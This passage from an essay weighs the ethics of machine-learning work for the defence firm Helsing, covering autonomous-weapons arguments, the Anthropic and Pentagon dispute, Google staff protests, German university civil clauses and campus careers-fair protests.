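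The two beliefs are consistent if willing engineers are common but excellent ones are rare. Helsing would then fill the post with someone worse, as in the table. But the applicant then has to accept responsibility for the whole difference, including the 15 errors.

### Five kinds of work

Lepora and Goodin's criteria help compare the jobs a machine-learning researcher might do at a company like Helsing, but they don't produce a single ranking.

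A programmer who maintains a free, general-purpose library that Helsing downloads bears almost no responsibility for what the company's drones do. If Helsing pays the programmer to write the same library, they have joined the project, though their link to any particular attack is still remote. Walzer separated workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. An internal tool at an arms company is closer to what soldiers need to fight, and it may end up in several weapons.

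Safety testers try to prevent errors, which makes their job look like the easiest to defend, but in the invented example the army made more attacks because the error rate fell. A tester whose report clears a drone for use is also much closer to the attack than someone who writes a software library. The job is easiest to defend if a bad test result can delay the product.

Radar-signal classification software can recognise a missile battery's radar and warn a pilot in time to escape, which is hard to object to in a just war. The same identification can help another aircraft destroy the battery, so the work isn't purely defensive. Still, the software mostly identifies military equipment, and a person usually decides whether to attack after the classification. In an unjust war, the engineer would be protecting the aggressor's bombers.

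The opponents of an air-combat agent such as Centaur are nearly all military aircraft, so it poses less risk to civilians than a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, although forces have shot down airliners by mistake. Keeping the agent under human control is the greater worry, because air combat moves too fast for a person to approve every manoeuvre, and there will be strong pressure to let the agent decide when to fire as well.

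A researcher who works on target recognition for a strike drone builds the model that identifies objects as targets. If the model misidentifies an object and the operator accepts the result, someone may die because of an error that a better model would have avoided. The researcher's contribution is specific, essential and foreseeable, so this job needs the strongest assurance about the customer and the cause. A careful engineer can also spare the most people in this job, provided the army doesn't cancel the gain by attacking more often.

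### Weapons that select their own targets

So far a person has approved each attack. Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons even when the war is just and the weapon is accurate.

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and that there may be no such person when a fully autonomous weapon kills. In his view, it is unfair to blame the programmers if they disclosed the weapon's limits, because whoever deployed it accepted the risk. It is also unfair to blame the commander if the machine chose a target that no order determined, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Philosophers call this lack of a responsible person the responsibility gap.

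If Sparrow is right, engineers are partly excused from blame for particular deaths, but they are wrong to build the weapon in the first place. His argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. A commander who orders 12,000 attacks with a recogniser known to err 2% of the time can expect about 240 errors, without knowing which attacks they will be. Armies already hold people responsible for taking that kind of risk with artillery. The gap in responsibility looks more serious where nobody can estimate the error rate, for example because the enemy has changed its camouflage or the drone is in unfamiliar terrain.

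In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that people could close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance for what an unpredictable system does. They called this a "moral gambit". This only partly answers Sparrow, because they thought the gambit could be justified for non-lethal systems but not for lethal ones.

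The roboticist Ronald Arkin defended autonomy on the grounds that human soldiers behave badly. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and that it feels no anger or desire for revenge. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that blocks attacks that would break the laws of war. He didn't say that existing robots met this standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they did.

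In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argued that killing without emotion is not an improvement. They compared autonomous weapons with earlier forms of systematic killing, in which people treated victims as objects and lost some of their own capacity for moral judgement. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of pity or doubt, and a system built to process targets quickly leaves less room for either.

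Arkin is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers, who commit atrocities. But Renic and Schwarz's worry also applies to weapons that nominally have a human in the loop, because an operator who has only seconds for each target has little opportunity for pity. So an engineer who relies on Helsing's policy of human approval mostly avoids Sparrow's objection, but avoids Renic and Schwarz's only if operators have the time and willingness to say no.

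### Refusing, and arguing from inside

MacAskill granted that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thought many people are in a different situation. Some have no deep commitment against the industry. Students often haven't formed one yet, which seems true of many of the people Helsing meets at hackathons. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. MacAskill cited Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and who arguably showed more integrity by staying than by leaving.

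Integrity is a good reason to refuse for a researcher who objects to all killing in war, or who has looked at Helsing's safeguards and found them too weak, even if the person hired instead would be somewhat less careful. It permits them to refuse, but it doesn't show that colleagues who accept are acting wrongly. Someone whose real objection is that the drones might kill civilians should care a great deal about who takes the job instead.

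Many engineers hope to avoid the choice by joining and pressing for limits from inside. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the best recent test of how far a supplier can hold a military customer to limits. Anthropic was already supplying the military under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

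Anthropic refused to supply its AI for fully autonomous weapons, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

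DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who decides and how firmly the contract binds. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the Pentagon's compromise wording would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the Pentagon. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she held that it may choose another supplier but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October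 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree. No decision had been reported by early December.

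Meanwhile the Pentagon replaced Claude. At the end of August it added Grok and ChatGPT to its AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about two months later than planned because Claude was embedded in so many systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of a BBC report). Amodei had said that the Pentagon would only contract with companies that accept "any lawful use", so the companies supplying the replacements presumably accepted something close to it.

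This supports the replaceability argument up to a point. Anthropic had the first frontier models on the government's classified networks, yet the Pentagon managed without it about seven months after the designation. Amodei had promised to help with a smooth handover. But Anthropic kept its models out of uses it thought unsafe, and it forced a public argument about limits that would otherwise have stayed in the contracts.

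The case is weaker evidence about individual engineers, since Anthropic was a company bargaining with a customer. An engineer at Helsing can withhold only their own labour and has much less money for lawyers. Their influence depends on how hard they would be to replace. An engineer who takes the job to change the company from inside is therefore counting on being hard to replace, and can't also excuse the work by saying that someone else would have built the weapon.

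## How researchers and universities have responded

Engineers have more influence when they object together than alone, and in 2018 a protest by several thousand Google employees largely succeeded. Google had signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage in Project Maven. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 staff signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and that at least a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to promise never to develop military technology. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

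Google did not meet the academics' demands. The AI principles it published that month ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms, but Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. To explain the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Helsing makes a similar argument. Reil's old question about Google's best engineers now looks dated, since Google wants them to do some national security work.

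### The Google letter of 2026

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents had signed a protest letter. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", and its organisers told The Next Web that "Maven is not over".

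Google signed a deal with the Pentagon despite internal opposition. The deal allows the technology to be used for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. It includes wording that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

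About 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees at the time of Maven and has more than twice as many now, so the share who signed fell from about one in twenty to about one in two hundred.

Some of that decline probably reflects a change of opinion since Russia invaded Ukraine. But a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, and some didn't know about the letter either. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google also had better reasons to hold firm than in 2018, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing them.

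Protest had more effect at OpenAI. After its own Pentagon deal, staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have mattered more than the staff's objections, and Helsing has no consumers who could boycott it.

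Much of the anger at Google came from people who had not expected to do military work. The DeepMind researcher said "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help harm people. Most Helsing employees can't make that complaint, because they applied to a defence company. Google's policy change may make recruitment harder for Helsing, since a researcher who wants to do defence work no longer has to leave Google.

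### The KAIST boycott and two surveys

Academics have also put pressure on each other. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries. They said in April that they would neither visit KAIST nor work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott within days.

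The centre stayed open. The boycotters had asked for a promise and could not check what the centre did afterwards. Their demand was also narrow enough that Helsing's policy of human approval would arguably meet it. That July, thousands of researchers signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. A signatory could probably work on the HX-2 without breaking the pledge, as long as Helsing keeps to its policy.

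For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about one in six of those they invited. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to other military work, particularly software for logistics.

Most of Helsing's research falls between those two, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers would object to building, say, a target recogniser for the HX-2.

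A 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, surveyed AI professionals in the United States about working on Pentagon projects. More of them were positive or neutral than negative. The two results are compatible because the questions and respondents differed. Both surveys are now historical evidence, since researchers collected the answers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while many of Helsing's recruits were still at school or university.

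### How a civil clause works

German universities can refuse military work more formally by adopting a civil clause (Zivilklausel), a commitment to research and teach only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The Allies pressed for early versions after the Second World War at what is now the Technical University of Berlin and at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. Student movements and trade unions later spread the idea. According to AStA Paderborn's *Civil Clause*, a student-government guide, more than 70 universities have a clause, up from 12 in 2009.

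Most clauses are promises that a university makes in its constitution, its mission statement or a resolution of its senate. Bremen and Thuringia go further and require their universities by law to adopt one. The Technical University of Ilmenau, in Thuringia, has an unusually detailed procedure:

1. A researcher who registers a project must state that it is not directly military or arms research.
2. The president's office checks the statement.
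3. If the statement is missing or doubtful, the ethics committee must hear the researcher.
4. The president makes the final decision, and reports to the public every year.

Few civil clauses have such extensive enforcement procedures. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research, which makes it hard for a university to stop a professor who ignores the clause, and some universities that have one still work with the armed forces. In *Prüfung auf Einhaltung der Zivilklausel!* (2025), the University of Hamburg's student parliament accused the science faculty of breaking the university's clause by working with the French arms company Thales, and demanded an immediate end to the collaboration.

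Machine learning is especially hard to police because much of it is dual use, with both civilian and military applications. A paper on detecting vehicles in poor light isn't directly arms research, but Helsing's engineers can read it as soon as it's published.

A civil clause normally covers research, teaching and study, so it doesn't stop Helsing from hiring graduates or, as usually worded, from having a stand at a careers fair. A master's thesis written at a defence company is a less clear case, because it is still part of a degree. AStA Paderborn reads a clause as also ruling out cooperation and funding contracts with defence companies. On that reading, a sponsored professorship would break the clause, and sponsorship of a student racing team might.

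Not all supporters of the clauses want Germany to give up military research. Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) argues that such research should mostly take place outside public universities, which should study misuse and dual use openly. The group worries that military funding will influence which topics researchers choose, and that secrecy and publication bans will damage international cooperation. These concerns are serious in a field that publishes as quickly as machine learning, and they would apply even if every weapon went to a country defending itself.

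### Bavaria's ban

Bavaria, Helsing's home state, has banned civil clauses, which restrict university research to civilian uses. The ban is part of a July 2024 law to support the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. The draft law, quoted in slides from ZaPF, a conference of physics students, was meant to secure the armed forces' "unhindered access" to university research while they restored their readiness to defend Germany and its allies. Under the draft, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and would have to if the science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, found it necessary for national security.

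Before the law passed, staff and students at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) circulated a petition, *As staff and students at TUM, we demand transparency*. They wanted TUM to publish its military funding and research agreements, take on no more military work and adopt a civil clause. They feared that a future far-right government would inherit the power to direct research, and that researchers might share legal responsibility for what the arms industry supplied to Israel during the war in Gaza.

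The petitioners also asked how people could judge the ethics of their work "if we are forced to work on weapons of mass destruction". This was an exaggeration, since none of the quoted provisions concerned such weapons. But their concern about compulsion was reasonable, and it was the part of the case that succeeded.

An education union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law, and the Bavarian constitutional court ruled in March 2026. According to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the state may tell universities in general terms to cooperate with the Bundeswehr. The court struck down the power to compel them, because only the federal government may legislate on defence.

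The ban on civil clauses survived, but the court dismissed that part of the case as inadmissible and did not fully decide whether the ban is constitutional. The court said the ban protects individual researchers, because a university can no longer stop them from letting the military use their results, and gives the military no right to take results without permission. It added that only a body with a right to academic self-government could complain that the ban infringed that right, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. AStA Paderborn therefore overstates the decision when it says the court ruled that states may ban the clauses. The union GEW Bayern called the decision a great success overall in *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026).

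### Helsing as a university partner

In early 2026 the Technical University of Munich (TUM) founded a Security and Defense Alliance with the Bundeswehr University Munich and a group of companies. TUM's *European security, defense, and technological sovereignty* lists Helsing among the partners, alongside Airbus, Hensoldt, SAP and others. The alliance plans research in AI and autonomy, shared test facilities, and teaching and doctoral training in defence technology. The training could help Helsing recruit, though TUM did not announce what each partner would pay or receive.

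In TUM's *The Responsibility of Universities for Protecting Democracy and Freedom* (2026), the university's president, Thomas Hofmann, said that Germany had relied for too long on Russia for energy and on the United States for security, and had naively left modern defence technology to other countries. He thinks universities have a duty to help protect society because they receive a lot of public money and produce technology that could be used for defence. He also argued that individual researchers should decide whether to use their expertise for defence, and that university leaders have no right to decide for them. Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, said that "deterrence cannot be achieved through lengthy debates about civil clauses."

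Hofmann's point about individual freedom is his best argument against a civil clause, at least for professors who choose their own projects. It is weaker for a doctoral student whose supervisor accepts defence money, since refusing may mean finding a new supervisor. TUM's leadership is also not leaving the matter to individuals, because it has built an alliance to encourage defence research, which will probably influence what its researchers work on.

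TUM's student representatives, the Studentische Vertretung der TUM, accepted Hofmann's call for responsibility and asked for more oversight. Their *Stellungnahme "Ethik-Komitee"* says that the existing ethics committee examines how researchers carry out a project but not what the results are for. It proposes an independent committee, with students and outside experts, to review partnerships and dual-use research. The proposal is unclear about whether this committee could only recommend a pause to the university senate or could also reject research before publication. An advisory role looks much easier to defend than a power to reject research, which would restrict researchers at least as much as a civil clause does and which Bavaria's law might well forbid.

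The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where Helsing backs a student racing team, has chosen a middle course. In *Security-relevant Research*, KIT's leaders say they have an obligation to help protect society through work in areas including drone defence, sensors and cybersecurity. Participation in defence research is voluntary "in principle", and an ethics committee reviews projects. KIT says it will not work on specific weapon systems, partly because an open university can't meet the secrecy requirements. KIT's leaders and Scientists for Future largely agree on secrecy. KIT has yet to define its red lines, and a vision model that a company could later put in a strike drone would be a good test of them.

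### The dispute at Paderborn

Paderborn University's senate weakened its civil clause on 8 July 2026, although no law in North Rhine-Westphalia banned such clauses. The old text committed research, teaching, study and knowledge transfer "exclusively" to civilian and peaceful purposes. According to AStA Paderborn, the version planned before the vote said only that the university "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society".

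The same guide gives the reasons for the change. The state was preparing a higher-education law that emphasised defence, and Germany's science council had recommended a more open attitude to security research. A university with a strict clause risked losing government money for dual-use projects. Critics also say that such clauses stop scientists from choosing their own subjects, and that national defence helps keep the peace.

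Two weeks later the student parliament, the Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn, condemned the decision by eight votes to one, with two abstentions. Its *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026) objects that the senate held no real debate. The final wording arrived shortly before the senate voted, and its proposers presented it as the agreed position of all non-professorial academic staff, which the students say was untrue. The students say the university's leaders mainly argued that civil clauses are unconstitutional and relied on an employment lawyer on the university's staff instead of a constitutional lawyer. The students also thought it wrong for a university with so many foreign students to risk contributing to deaths in their home countries.

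If the students' account is right, the procedure was poor, whatever one thinks of the result. The constitutional argument remains unsettled. The Bavarian court's remarks about individual freedom partly support it, but they concerned a state's decision to ban clauses, not a university's right to keep one.

### Careers fairs

Protests at careers fairs affect recruitment more directly than civil clauses do. In January 2025 The Times reported that about 20 defence companies had stopped attending university careers events in Britain. Arab News' *Pro-Palestinian protesters target military and defense industry recruiters at UK universities* repeated the figure and attributed the withdrawals to security concerns. GB News' *RAF forced to axe stalls at university job fairs over security concerns* said the firms "were stopped from attending", which implies that they did not choose to withdraw. Both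 articles rely on The Times' reporting, so they don't independently confirm the number.

Videos showed Royal Air Force recruiters closing or leaving their stands during protests. The Jewish Chronicle's *Student activists forced RAF to close stand at one university fair* named Edinburgh, Manchester, Sheffield and several other universities where protests had affected fairs. It also quoted the head of the defence industry's trade body, who said that companies had been "excluded" from recruiting on campus. The effect on the companies' graduate hiring is much less clear, since students can also apply online.

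The government sided with the companies. UK Defence Journal's *Safety at university recruitment events under scrutiny* quotes a reply in which the defence minister Maria Eagle said that defence staff should be able to present careers to students "free from intimidation". Liberty Investigates' *UK universities offered to monitor students’ social media for arms firms* reports that some universities offered to watch students' posts for signs of protest. Jinsella Kennaway, of the campaign group Demilitarise Education, called such surveillance a betrayal of universities' purpose. A university can protect recruiters from threats without reporting on students who only plan to hold up a banner.

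Some students have tried to bar arms companies from careers fairs. University of Manchester's *Our commitment* explains that the students' union bans defence organisations from its premises, including for careers events. They can still attend fairs elsewhere on campus, and students can filter exhibitors by sector. In Karlsruhe, AStA KIT's *Antrag an das Studierendenparlament* proposed that the students' representatives ask KIT to exclude Rheinmetall and the engine maker MTU from its fair, along with Coca-Cola and a betting company. The motion objected to the two defence firms mainly over equipment that had reached Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

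At Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, protests have grown more disruptive. In March 2025 students protested at the Thales stand at a career fair over a drone that Thales had developed with the Israeli company Elbit, according to Cursor's *Protest against electronics company Thales at Career Expo*. A year later demonstrators occupied a roof during the same fair (Cursor, *Demonstrators occupy roof of Matrix building on TU/e campus*), and the mayor ordered an end to the protest on safety grounds.

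Other students are keen to meet such employers. TUM Venture Labs' *Startup Career Fair 2026* (2026) offered internships, thesis projects and jobs at aerospace and defence start-ups, and 366 people signed up. The event page names no exhibitors, so the sign-ups are evidence of interest in the sector but not in Helsing specifically.

### Reactions to Helsing itself

Almost all of this opposition concerns military research or arms employers in general. The TUM petition, the proposal for an ethics committee and the Karlsruhe motion do not mention Helsing, and the 2025 disputes at Hamburg and Eindhoven were about Thales. Universities that have dealt with Helsing have mostly welcomed it, TUM through its alliance and École Polytechnique by inviting Bordes to speak. Probably the best-known protest against Helsing came from musicians. In 2025 several bands, including Deerhoof and Massive Attack, moved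 to take their music off Spotify because its co-founder Daniel Ek had invested in Helsing through his investment firm.

The lack of academic protest against Helsing is not good evidence of approval. The company is young, and few students may know what it makes. Campus protests have also focused on who receives the weapons, above all Israel and Saudi Arabia, while Helsing's best-known customer is Ukraine. If Helsing's choice of customers explains the lack of protest, one unpopular sale could lead to protests.
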